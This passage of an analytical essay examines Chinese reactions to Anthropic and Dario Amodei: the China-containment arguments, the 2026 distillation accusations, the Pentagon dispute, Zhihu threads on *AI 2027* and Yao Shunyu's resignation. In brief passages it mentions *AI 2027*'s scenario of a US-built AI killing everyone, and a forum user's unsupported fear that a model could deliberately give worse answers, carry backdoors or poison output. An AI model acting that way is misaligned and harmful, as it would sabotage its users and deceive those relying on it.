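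Amodei would be applying a double standard if he excused American models for the same failure. He claimed that they had done better, but he gave no scores in the interview and the tester was a competitor, so a Chinese reader had to take his word for it. The suspicion about the drain of talent is reasonable, because every good engineer who moves from Hangzhou to San Francisco adds to the American lead that Amodei wanted, whether or not the move improves safety.

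### A real fear put to use

The most careful of the early replies came from an investment blog, 子川投资笔记 ("Zichuan's Investment Notes"), which tried to reconstruct what Amodei believed rather than accuse him of lying. It concluded that he thinks the US must stay ahead because it can't judge how fast China is moving. It also concluded that containing China matters more to him than AI safety itself, since he would be free to concentrate on safety if China were weak, and that he wants dialogue with China, but on Western terms. The blog said this reasoning implicitly makes China responsible for the risks of American AI.

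The blog's second conclusion reverses Amodei's argument, which treats the American lead as a way to gain time for safety. But the blog was right that his plan makes American caution depend on Chinese weakness. It was also right about dialogue. Amodei said that the world would eventually need some form of international AI governance, that it would go better if the US led in setting it up, and that the US should negotiate "from a place of strength". A Chinese official could accept everything he says about the dangers and still find nothing attractive in that offer.

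This form of the charge requires only that Amodei means what he says about AI and that the policies he bases on it fall mainly on China. It does not depend on a hidden motive, so it is hardly an accusation of bad faith, and a supporter of Amodei could agree with most of it.

The best reply to every form of the charge is that Dario Amodei also asked for limits on American companies. In the February interview he spoke favourably of laws to measure the risks of AI systems and perhaps one day to restrict those systems, which would bind his own company too. In September he defended the restrictions on China but also asked Washington for basic transparency rules. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, counts AI companies among the dangers. He wrote that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say, in a passage reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).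 The other American texts of 2025 also support this reply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed an American monopoly on superintelligence, and in *AI 2027* the machine that kills everyone is built in the US.

The weakness of this reply is that the two sets of limits are very unequal. In a 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had until then mostly asked for transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data on how AI affects jobs, and that these measures were not enough. Such a programme would require American companies to publish information about their models, but would prevent Chinese companies from buying the chips they need to train theirs. Amodei could answer that he asks for an additional remedy because he regards an authoritarian state as an additional danger. That would be consistent, but he would also be admitting that the programme treats China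 differently because it is China, or at least because of how China is governed.

### One week in February 2026

These readings can be tested against an accusation Anthropic made a year later. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which the company published on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, or roughly 1%, to DeepSeek, by far the most famous of the three.

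Anthropic conceded that distillation is a common and legitimate method, which companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objected to the false accounts and to the dangers of the copied models. It said these would probably lack the original's protections against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and that an authoritarian government could use them for surveillance or war. It also argued that copying on this scale takes advanced chips, so the discovery strengthened the case for export controls. It added that people were wrong to see these laboratories' rapid progress as a sign that the controls had failed. Amodei had drawn the same conclusion from DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and it is hard to think of any Chinese success that Anthropic would have counted as evidence against the controls.

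On the same day, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned Anthropic to the Pentagon and demanded that it remove its limits on military use of Claude. Three days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries such as the Chinese firm Huawei.

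Chinese commentators found this very funny. ChinaTalk described irony as the strongest emotion on social media, because the company that had done most to portray China as a threat now shared a label with Huawei. ChinaTalk's account is a reporter's impression and includes no counts, like the collection from a year earlier, but it draws on better-known outlets.

### The thief who cries thief

The distillation charges had already drawn the response 贼喊捉贼 (*zei han zhuo zei*), the thief crying "stop thief", which ChinaTalk came across repeatedly. Guanxin (关心), a column on the privately owned nationalist news site Guancha, was among those arguing that Anthropic had trained its models on material taken from the internet without permission and now called the same behaviour an attack when Chinese companies did it.

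CGAIG's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a second analysis from the Fudan centre, gave details in May. Writers had sued Anthropic for downloading about seven million pirated books. In June 2025 a California court found that training on lawfully acquired books might be legal, but it let the claims about the pirated copies proceed. Anthropic agreed in September to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The researchers also noted that university teams at Stanford and Berkeley had built models partly from the output of OpenAI's systems, and that no one in Washington had called it theft. Elon Musk made the same joke as the Chinese commentators, asking how anyone dared to steal what Anthropic had stolen from human programmers.

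The charge is strong on copyright, and the settlement makes it difficult to dismiss. Another of the Fudan examples is weaker. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, had built its model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted this only after developers found the name in its software. But Moonshot had released Kimi openly for others to build on, while Anthropic had forbidden what it accused Moonshot of doing. None of these examples bears on whether a copied model without safeguards would be dangerous.

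Anthropic said in its announcement that it had traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek by examining data about their requests. Guanxin also took this as evidence that a closed company can watch and punish its users in the name of security, which made Anthropic "the most powerful advertisement for open-source AI". ChinaTalk objected that companies with open models also sell access over the internet and can see much the same data. Guanxin's point holds only for people who run an open model on their own machines, as large companies and universities can.

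The technology and business outlet 36Kr explained Anthropic's accusations as lobbying, arguing that the company had timed them to coincide with its Pentagon talks in the hope that the threat from China would help it win the contract dispute. The timing is striking, but TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that OpenAI had sent a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a congressional committee on 12 February, and OpenAI had no such dispute. Anthropic had also written about distillation the previous September. 36Kr was right that Anthropic used its record on China in the quarrel. In his statement to the Pentagon, Amodei cited the company's support for chip controls and the several hundred million dollars it had given up by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, presenting both as proof of loyalty. But he then refused the Pentagon's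 demand, which suggests that keeping the contract was not his only aim.

### Red lines in both directions

Another column on Guancha, by Xinzhi Observatory (心智观察所), argued that Anthropic had been consistent. In its view, Amodei's main concern was that highly capable AI is dangerous in anyone's hands unless someone restrains it. The column traced this idea to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It said that his language about national security had in practice made him a participant in America's technological contest with China, but that he had started from worry about "capability proliferation", the spread of dangerous abilities, rather than hostility to any nation. The column used this to explain how he could accuse Chinese companies and refuse the US military in the same week, and concluded that Anthropic "draws red lines in both directions".

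Anthropic refused to relax its safety limits when the Pentagon asked, and the American government punished it. That contradicts the simplest version of the hegemony charge, which holds that safety is only a shield for American power, but a milder version survives. Amodei opened his statement by saying that he wanted AI to help democracies "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". He objected to mass surveillance at home but expressly supported foreign intelligence work. He called today's AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons but allowed that such weapons may one day be critical to American defence. The Fudan researchers emphasised these points in June, when they argued that Anthropic's red lines mainly protect Americans. Amodei and Hegseth disagreed about what the US may do with its power, but neither doubted that it should have more power than China.

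The dispute counts against the commercial reading if that reading means Anthropic will avoid principles that cost it money. The company told a court that the government's action could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Before the dispute, Weijin Research (未尽研究), an independent analysis firm, had suggested that Anthropic's safety-first approach was both a moral standard and a commercial moat. A costly refusal does make a reputation for safety more convincing, so the company may have both motives. But if critics call it greed when Anthropic wins a contract and advertising when it loses one, no event could count as evidence against their view.

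Those who expected a double standard could point to the pirated books, and to Anthropic's refusal to help watch Americans while it traced Chinese users through their data. But the refusal, in February, went against their larger claim, because Anthropic was applying a safety rule to its own government even though this hurt the company. Some Chinese experts found the rule sensible. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at the Fudan centre, said that current language models were too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to Yang (2026), in *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*. Amodei makes almost exactly the same argument about weapons, and it is acceptable in China when applied to the US military.

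The reading of Anthropic as sincere did best, because it was the only one that gave reason to expect both halves of the week. But Xinzhi Observatory goes too far when it leaves China out of the explanation. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that China might have taken a more liberal path in the previous 10 or 15 years, and that if it had, "my view on all of this would be completely different". Someone who cared only about the spread of capabilities would not have said that. Amodei fears both powerful AI and authoritarian governments, and the second fear explains why his red lines for Washington are so much narrower than those for Beijing. The remark comes from the exchange in the WeChat translation that disappeared, so some of his Chinese critics may never have read it.

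There is some evidence for his fear about military use. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) reported that Reuters had examined more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patent applications and found that several institutions with military links had used the output of American models. This supports the general worry about distillation, but it does not show that DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax passed anything to the military, or that distillation accounts for much of their progress. The Fudan researchers credited that progress largely to DeepSeek's own improvements in model design, which no one can obtain by collecting another model's answers.

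### What governments did with the argument

Anthropic's warnings were sincere, but others still used them for their own ends. The Fudan analysis of May 2026 traces the distillation complaint from a company announcement to government policy. In April the White House issued a memorandum against "industrial-scale" copying by foreign entities, chiefly in China, and a House committee advanced a bill on the theft of American models together with stricter controls on chip-making equipment. The State Department told its embassies to raise the matter abroad and named the same three Chinese companies. Meanwhile OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about Chinese distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023 for safety research. The researchers saw this as turning security into a bargaining chip. They write from a Chinese university and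 play down the fraudulent accounts, but the sequence of events is documented and is the best support for the claim that American safety institutions have become tools of competition with China.

The same argument could be used against Anthropic. In March 2026 *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, pointed out that the company had helped persuade Washington that frontier AI was powerful enough to need controls like those on weapons. The Pentagon then reasoned that something so powerful could not be left to a private firm. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two newest models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all its customers.

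## What users wrote on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu

Anyone who registers on Zhihu can answer a question. On 4 April 2025, the day after *AI 2027* came out, a user asked what people thought of these predictions by a former OpenAI researcher. The answers ranged from respect for the forecasters to fury at them. When the LessWrong analysis *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* recorded the page, the question had at least 36 answers, 238 followers and 155,480 views. The analysis summarises the answers and names five of the users, but it gives no upvote counts, so it doesn't show which answers other readers liked best.

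### Respect, doubt and anger

One user, Arima Kana, wrote a critical answer but took the forecast more seriously because earlier predictions by the former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had come true. In 2021 Kokotajlo had published a scenario for the years up to 2026 that foresaw, among other things, American restrictions on the sale of AI chips. This record is a good reason to read him carefully, but it is weaker evidence for the later part of *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over the research and progress becomes much faster than anything he had forecast before.

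Hu Yiming accepted that AI might advance quickly, but placed *AI 2027* within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" common in circles around OpenAI. The name fits Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called for an American crash programme, better than it fits Kokotajlo and his colleagues, whose fictional race ends in disaster. Hu also questioned their assumptions about how hard alignment is and warned against developing AGI in secret. *AI 2027* gives that warning some support, because in the scenario OpenBrain keeps its best model from the public and few outsiders can check whether it is safe. Publishing such a model would let outsiders check it, but would also let anyone run it.

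Another user, Zhang Shengwu, thought that unstable politics and human behaviour could upset both the predicted dates and the prospects for alignment. The objection seems right, and it applies to any month-by-month forecast.

Trisimo Cui Simo and Zhao Ling dismissed the scenario from Kokotajlo's group as "semi-science fiction". They suspected that it was less a technical forecast than an attempt to influence American policy. The group did hope that officials would listen, as most forecasters do, but that doesn't make the forecast insincere. It also isn't obvious which policy the scenario supports, since an official who believed it might well conclude that the AI race was the main danger.

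Users repeatedly complained about China's role as the antagonist in *AI 2027*. Hu Yiming objected to it too, especially to the treatment of chip controls. Another user claimed that 28% of OpenAI's people were Chinese immigrants and asked why "former OpenAI people hate China". Kokotajlo is a poor representative of OpenAI, which he left because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. Some users went much further and wrote that Beijing should "reunite with Taiwan" or take a harder line with the US, even though *AI 2027* describes an arms race that kills everyone.

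The LessWrong analysts did not count how many answers took each position, and the positions overlap. Hu Yiming believed in fast progress, doubted the forecasters on alignment and disliked their portrayal of China, all in one answer. That answer would fit two or three groups if the thread were sorted into worried, dismissive and anti-American answers.

The analysts thought the users had read the scenario in English, partly because they also referred to Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and other figures in the Western debate. The users' anger is further evidence. AI Era had removed China from its timeline, so nobody could have learned from it what there was to be angry about. At least some of these users had read the original or heard about it from someone who had.

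The analysts also called the thread "more honest, unfiltered". It was franker than the news articles, though Zhihu also filters what its users write.

### One answer for every 4,300 views

Nearly everyone who saw the thread left no answer. It had 155,480 views and 36 answers, or one answer for about every 4,300 views. Someone who returns to the page can be counted again, but even if the average reader opened it three times, there were about 52,000 readers and roughly one in 1,400 wrote an answer.

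Readers of such sites normally stay silent. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, only about 22% of registered users have ever posted a question or answer that earned an upvote, according to White (2025) of the Ivey Research Office in Canada. The share who respond to any single question must be far smaller. The low ratio on Zhihu shows that the answers came from a tiny, self-selected group, perhaps because they knew the subject, felt strongly about it or wanted followers. It doesn't show that other readers were bored by *AI 2027* or afraid to discuss it.

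The ratio may also overstate how reluctant people were to write. The LessWrong analysts noted that Zhihu had locked the question by 7 April after accepting it as a trending post. If the lock stopped new answers, all the answers date from the first three days, while views could keep rising. Those three days were a holiday weekend in China, and the original is 71 pages of English, so some users may have answered before reading much of it. A trending post also reaches people who never looked for the subject, so part of the 155,480 views reflects Zhihu's promotion of the thread.

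The 36 Zhihu answers are weak evidence of what viewers overall thought. If 36 viewers had been picked at random and all had answered, with half of them hostile, the share of hostile viewers overall could still be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The actual answers are less reliable because they came from volunteers, and even a thousand would not fix that if the same sort of people wrote them all.

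### How an answer reaches the top

Upvotes look like a remedy, since far more people vote than write. But the answer at the top of a Zhihu page is not necessarily the one with the most votes. *Improved Online Wilson Score Interval Method for Community Answer Quality Ranking* (2018) lists Zhihu among the sites that rank answers by the Wilson score, a formula that treats the voters as a sample and estimates how low the true share of approval might be. For an answer with n votes, of which a share p are upvotes, the usual lower bound is

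(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose one answer has 300 upvotes and 60 downvotes. Its score is about 79%. An answer with ten upvotes and no downvotes scores only 72%, because ten votes are too few to trust. But with 40 upvotes and no downvotes the score rises to 91%, and that answer moves ahead of the one that 300 people liked.

Zhihu may have changed its ranking formula since 2018. If the current one is similar, an answer ranks highest when almost nobody votes against it. A patriotic attack on an American company might therefore rank well. An answer that divides readers, such as one defending part of Amodei's case, would rank low even if hundreds of people agreed with it.

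An early lead can also sustain itself. In the experiment reported in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), an answer's position on the page seemed to affect its popularity more than its quality did. *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020) used simulations to show that when a site ranks answers by popularity, the first few votes can lock a worse answer into first place, and that the order is hardest to predict when the answers are about equally good. Neither paper is about Zhihu. But in April 2025 nobody could prove a forecast for 2027 right or wrong, so readers had little to judge the answers by except style and position, and luck probably had a good deal to do with which answer came first.

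*‘I Am Patriotic, but. . .’* (Zhang, Pu and Fang, 2025) examines political disclaimers, the patriotic statements people put before criticism of the government, in posts from two large Chinese platforms between 2018 and 2022. It attributes the habit to pressure from the state, the platforms and other users, who attack anyone they consider disloyal. Some complaints about anti-China bias in *AI 2027* may have served the same purpose, making it safer to add that the Americans had a point about alignment. This is a guess, since the study concerns criticism of Beijing rather than agreement with foreigners, and a disclaimer would read the same as a sincere complaint.

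### Hostility that was there before

Many Zhihu users disliked American policy long before they read about superintelligence. In *One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) compared what Zhihu users and People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, wrote about the United States between 2011 and 2022. They collected 215,708 Zhihu answers on American politics, society and the economy, extracted the passages around words for the US, and used a language model to classify them. The model labelled 76,116 of the 150,996 relevant passages, about half, as negative. Its labels matched Zhang and Zhou's own coding about 72% of the time, so the true share could be some way above or below half.

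This is only a rough baseline for 2025, because the data stop in 2022 and the threads weren't about technology. Still, if half of what Zhihu users wrote about the US was already negative, a thread full of irritation at an American scenario about China is close to what one would expect on any American subject. Since the other half wasn't negative, the more favourable answers on *AI 2027* weren't unusual either.

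Users also did more than repeat the official line. Zhang and Zhou found that People's Daily blamed America's social problems on its democracy, while Zhihu users blamed liberal elites and capitalism. The suspicion that Silicon Valley forecasters had a political purpose is closer to the Zhihu users' criticism. People can share that suspicion without having any faith in the Chinese system, and many Americans do.

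Technology had also been a source of resentment for years. *The Comments of Chinese Zhihu Netizens on the U.S. Sanctions Against Huawei* covers a Zhihu discussion from May 2020, when Washington announced new measures against the company, and describes strong nationalist feeling online. Readers who had followed that dispute would notice the chip controls in *AI 2027* at once, but would find the scenario's claims about misaligned AI less familiar and much harder to judge.

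### Other forums on Anthropic and Amodei

Anthropic's rule of September 2025 gave Chinese programmers a more practical grievance. On 5 September, a day after the announcement, qrcoderlwq (2025) opened a thread on V2EX, a Chinese-language forum popular with software developers. The thread, *大家怎么看待 A 社最新发文* ("What does everyone think of Company A's latest post?"), quoted part of the notice with a Chinese translation. Eight months later it had 2,217 views and seven replies, one of them from qrcoderlwq.

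Users focused on the phrase *didui guojia* (敌对国家, "hostile countries"), which the translation used for "adversarial nations". One user was astonished that Anthropic had given China that label. Another replied that the US government had done so first. That is roughly right, since American trade rules list China as a "foreign adversary", but Anthropic chose its own wording and did not cite the list. Yao Shunyu, who disliked the same phrase, was still working at the company when it appeared. He resigned on 19 September, according to *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao 2025).

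A user called Neoth wrote two of the seven replies and took the phrase as a threat. Neoth argued that if China was hostile, American law would not stop Anthropic from stealing Chinese customers' business secrets, quietly giving them worse answers, planting backdoors or poisoning the output for anyone who tried distillation. Neoth offered no evidence that the company had done or planned any of this. Still, the fear is understandable in people who let Claude write code on their own machines, and Anthropic did later trace accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, though it did so to investigate what it considered fraud.

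One reply was just *haoshi* (好事), "a good thing". It may have been sincere or sarcastic, or the writer may have hoped that Chinese models would gain customers. Nobody mentioned AI escaping control, which was not in the notice either. The thread shows how a handful of programmers reacted to an insult and a loss of access, but it is little evidence of whether they believed the warnings.

The mood was less hostile in some WeChat groups where AI engineers, product managers and investors discussed Amodei's essay of January 2025. A member who works on policy translated some of their remarks in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. Many members thought Amodei wasn't entirely wrong but had left out important facts, and found the essay small-minded. One engineer complained that Amodei, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang were all calling for restrictions on China,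 so the argument was now about picking sides. Another member wrote, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter." The groups also argued about distillation. Someone cited a Chinese Academy of Sciences study as evidence that most leading models, apart from Claude and Gemini, showed high levels of it. An intellectual property lawyer doubted that training a model only on another model's outputs would count as substantial copying under copyright law.

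The most popular contribution was an engineer's long rebuttal, which agreed with Amodei more than its tone suggests. The engineer wrote that DeepSeek had made no fundamental breakthrough and had only been the first to get to a point that anyone could have reached as costs fell, which was much the same as what Amodei had said. The engineer also conceded that export controls would delay some Chinese work, and disagreed with him only about the long run, when the engineer expected other hardware and open research to make the controls useless. People can speak more freely in a private group than on Zhihu, but one person chose these remarks from groups he or she belonged to, and none of the remarks is about whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

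### Bigger threads in 2026

Zhihu threads on Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, had drawn nearly 280,000 views in less than four months by May 2026, when Calvin Duff published his analysis in AI Frontiers. Threads on *AI 2027* had drawn nearly 200,000 in more than a year. Anthropic was much better known by the time the essay came out, so the difference may reflect curiosity about the company as much as concern about AI.

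Duff gives little evidence of whether Zhihu users had become more sympathetic. He reports no votes and quotes only one user, who compared humanity to passengers in a car going over a cliff, without saying which essay the comment was about. His label "neutral" can fit an article, but it would be an odd description of a thread like the one on *AI 2027*, in which users took many different positions.

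In February 2026 ChinaTalk found a new nickname for Anthropic on Chinese social media, "AI Thanos" (AI灭霸), after the film villain who wipes out half of all living things. It referred to the fall in software shares, including a 13% drop in IBM's, after Anthropic released new products. The users who made the joke clearly thought that Anthropic's models were powerful, but they had in mind the harm to software companies.

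ChinaTalk also quoted a user of PTT, a forum in Taiwan, on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The user asked whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare to tell Chinese generals what they could and couldn't do with DeepSeek if the army used it. The question is close to Amodei's central argument about authoritarian governments. Taiwanese users have their own reasons to distrust Beijing, so the comment doesn't show what people on the mainland think, though a Zhihu user would take a risk by asking the same question.

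### Xiaohongshu

There seems to be no systematic study of how Xiaohongshu users responded to the American AI warnings. Responses on Zhihu are a poor substitute because Xiaohongshu's users are mostly young urban women, and many come for practical advice. Research on other subjects suggests some reasons the site is hard to study.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,862 posts and 403,054 comments about the "TikTok refugees", Americans who moved to Xiaohongshu in January 2025 when their government was about to ban TikTok. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (He, 2026) examined 6,723 comments from 11 official posts about the site's new translation feature and found mostly positive reactions. The two samples average about 216 and 611 comments per post, so collecting only posts would miss most of the conversation.

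Posts about the TikTok refugees and the translation feature were easy to find because everyone used the same name for the refugees and the feature had official posts. Worry about AI is harder to find because it has no common name or official posts. It might appear in a post about choosing a degree, a complaint about a lost job or a screenshot of something Amodei said, and a keyword search can miss text inside a picture. A search for AI *anquan* (safety or security) would also bring up advice on protecting personal data.

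Xiaohongshu's personalised feed is another obstacle, because two researchers with different accounts may see quite different reactions to the same essay. *Mitigating the anxiety emotion on consuming personalised feed in Chinese social media* (Shang, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes many users who hope to improve themselves and so keep reading posts that make them anxious. A frightening post about AI could thus become popular as career advice, with users liking it because they feared for their jobs or wanted to learn new skills, rather than because they believed AI might escape control.

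Posts can also vanish quickly. During the migration from TikTok, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, monitored far-right accounts and posts on Xiaohongshu and found many of them gone within a week. Moderators may well leave ordinary talk about AI alone, but the posts that remain are often cautious. Even with thousands of curious Americans on the site, discussions mostly avoided politics, according to London Review of Books' *Are you like us*. So if Xiaohongshu turned out to contain few posts attacking or defending Anthropic, users' caution about politics would explain that at least as well as indifference. A useful sample would need several new accounts, the same search terms on each, and copies of posts and comments from the day a warning came out.

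## Researchers and engineers who objected in public

Most users in these forum threads wrote under nicknames, but some Chinese researchers answered the American companies under their own names, including one who had worked at Anthropic.

### Yao Shunyu's resignation

Yao Shunyu (姚顺宇) studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford, left a research post at Berkeley after two weeks and joined Anthropic on 1 October 2024. He worked on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. On his home page, Yao lists research on programming and tool use that went into Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and further work that went into the Claude 4 models. Anthropic was trying to prevent Chinese access to these models.

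Another Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨) worked at OpenAI and then became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. The two men were in the same year at Tsinghua and are friends. They are easily confused because their names are spelled the same in English and differ only in the last Chinese character. The Tencent scientist is the one who took part by video in AGI-Next, a meeting of leading Chinese developers covered in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

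Yao, a physicist, explained his departure from Anthropic in a blog post on 6 October 2025, a week after he started at Google DeepMind. Most of the post is about why he gave up physics for AI, but near the end he gave two reasons for leaving. The first accounted for about 40% of his decision: "I strongly disagree with the anti-china statements Anthropic has made." He singled out the recent announcement that had called China an "adversarial nation", a reference to Anthropic's restriction on Chinese-owned companies. He said the other 60% was more complicated, and that he couldn't describe it because most of it involved internal information.

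Yao added that he believed most people at Anthropic would also disagree with the phrase "adversarial nation", but he still saw no way to stay. He had worked there for a year and must have known some colleagues' opinions. But the company had nearly 2,000 employees by then, and those who agreed with the phrase may not have told a Chinese colleague. His remark also concerned only the wording, which someone could dislike and still support export controls.

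Yao objected to what Anthropic said about his country. He did not mention AI risk in his post or accuse the company of exaggerating the dangers or using safety as a pretext, so the post is not an example of the anti-China reading. He also called Anthropic one of the best places for a physicist to start in AI, which suggests he did not think its main purpose was a fraud.

The state-backed newspaper Global Times reported his departure, and 51.ca, a Chinese-language site in Canada, reposted the report as *“强烈反对”公司反华言论,姚顺宇宣布跳槽* ("'Strongly opposed' to company's anti-China remarks, Yao Shunyu announces job change"). The headline was about the 40%, but the report also printed the post in English and Chinese, including the praise. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)*, a profile from June 2026, gave Anthropic's stance on China as his "reason for departure" and left out the larger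 share of his reasons, which he had refused to explain.

### What Yao thought of Anthropic's safety strategy

Yao talked about both subjects at length in a four-hour interview with a Chinese podcaster, recorded in early 2026 and released in May. The English transcript, Sozai's *Yao Shunyu*, comes from machine-translated subtitles, so the exact wording is unreliable, but his arguments are clear enough. He repeated the 40% figure and told listeners not to take it too literally. He meant that China had been a very big reason, though not the main one. Yao thought Amodei could hold whatever views he liked as a private person, but that it was emotional of a chief executive to push them so far.

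He also explained some of his other reasons for leaving. Anthropic had more than doubled in size during his year there, and he disliked colleagues who spent much of the day discussing grand principles on the company's chat system. He wanted to learn about models that generate images and video, among other things that Anthropic hardly worked on. He had been thinking about leaving for a month or more when he resigned. Anthropic had announced the restriction only 15 days earlier, so the announcement can't have given him the idea, though it may have led him to make the final decision.

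In the interview Yao did discuss the danger of AI. He found Anthropic's strategy naive. As he understood it, the company wanted to build the best model so that everyone would have to listen to it about safety. He thought that if Anthropic stopped, others would carry on and its voice would count for less, and he expected several companies to have excellent models whatever it did. In his view, people who wanted to prevent an AI crisis should look for an arrangement that enforces itself. His example was nuclear weapons, which several countries have, so each is deterred by what the others could do to it.

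The criticism is reasonable, and it also applies to Amodei's hope that an American lead would allow more time for safety. The nuclear example is less convincing. Deterrence works between governments that control their own weapons. A balance of power might discourage one state from attacking another with AI, but it would not restrain a system that people could no longer control. Governments have also tried hard to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and only nine states have them. Amodei could use the same example to defend export controls.

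Yao was worried about AI and called himself a famous pessimist. He expected the technology to make a small number of people stronger while most lost what made them valuable at work. He thought that within six to twelve months AI might be able to complete a research project by itself, from hypothesis to analysis of the results. Much of this resembled the American warnings, but he disagreed with Anthropic about China and about whether a single company could do anything to stop it.

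### An engineer's case against chip controls

A Chinese engineer whose rebuttal of Amodei circulated on WeChat in early 2025 objected instead to the export controls. Geopolitechs translated the rebuttal in full without naming the engineer.

The engineer began by presenting DeepSeek's success as ordinary, the work of a very efficient company following a path that others already knew. DeepSeek saved the results of earlier calculations so that the model didn't have to repeat them, and it used a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The engineer also credited reinforcement learning from human feedback, though R1 had needed little of it.

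The engineer then answered OpenAI's charge that DeepSeek had distilled ChatGPT, saying that DeepSeek could have reached the level of the experimental R1-Zero without any data from OpenAI. Researchers everywhere build on published papers, open code and shared engineering practice, so the engineer saw R1-Zero as evidence of how far knowledge had already spread rather than of theft. The engineer gave no evidence about what DeepSeek had actually done, arguing instead that it wouldn't have mattered.

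The engineer therefore expected the controls to fail in the long run. A country might be able to keep another from getting nuclear weapons, but the engineer thought AI would develop more like energy, semiconductors or cloud computing, where countries end up competing over infrastructure. The engineer also cited global investment and supply chains as reasons the controls would fail, and expected Europe, Japan and India to have advanced AI whether the US stayed ahead or China caught up.

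Semiconductors are a poor example for this argument. Nearly all of the most advanced chips come from one Taiwanese company, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, and that is why Washington can restrict their sale. Competition over infrastructure would also favour whichever country had more chips. The engineer and Yao both expected AI to spread, but the engineer contrasted it with nuclear weapons, which states can block, while Yao saw nuclear weapons as a model for living with a technology that states can't block.

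The engineer's biggest omission is how a lead could grow over time. Amodei feared, or hoped, that a temporary lead could become permanent because AI can help build better AI. The rebuttal mentions this possibility near the end, then repeats that nothing can stop AI from spreading. But even if every country eventually learned to build last year's models, one country could still pull further ahead with this year's.

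### Chip controls and the Chinese lag in 2026

By 2026 the controls had clearly not shut China out. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, published in June, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab estimated that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones and said the gap was obvious in programming. Amodei had said that the US could spend perhaps six months of a two-year lead on safety. If the lead is only six to nine months, the same delay would leave the US at most three months ahead, so by his standard the controls had not gained enough time.

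In an interview, Yao said the gap between Chinese and American AI had clearly been narrowing for a year or more, but that China was at a serious disadvantage in computing power and might never close it. He admired some Chinese products and thought the voice of ByteDance's Doubao assistant was probably the best in the world, though he ranked both Gemini and Claude ahead of Doubao as language models.

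Yao also thought that the shortage of computing power might have made Chinese companies unusually good at distillation, which he called an open secret. He partly agreed with Anthropic about the practice. He thought that simply training a model on Claude's answers was not very ethical as business and rather foolish, because it showed that a company had no idea what it wanted to build. He considered using another company's model to judge one's own model's answers a commercial grey area, but scientifically interesting.

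If he is right about distillation, both sides of the argument about chips are weaker. A laboratory that learns from American models depends on Americans building them first, so the engineer was too quick to call the data of DeepSeek's rivals irrelevant to Chinese progress in general. But chip controls don't stop this kind of learning. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude through fake accounts and asked Washington for help. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune that existing export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

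The controls may also have affected what Chinese companies tried to build. CNBC reported, in an article reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), that Chinese companies facing the controls concentrated on AI for factories and consumer electronics, while the leading American companies pursued AGI. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, had predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034. CNBC saw this changing as Chinese companies hired people from Silicon Valley, whose movement and ideas are much harder for Washington to restrict than chip sales. CNBC's example was the other Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent with the ambition of establishing a long-term AGI organisation in China.

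The engineer was therefore right that the controls would change the course of Chinese AI without stopping it. The larger claim, that the controls can't decide the outcome, is still open. A lag of several months might matter far more once the systems Amodei was writing about exist. Nobody can know, either, how far Chinese companies would have got by now with all the chips they wanted.

### Developers after the September restriction

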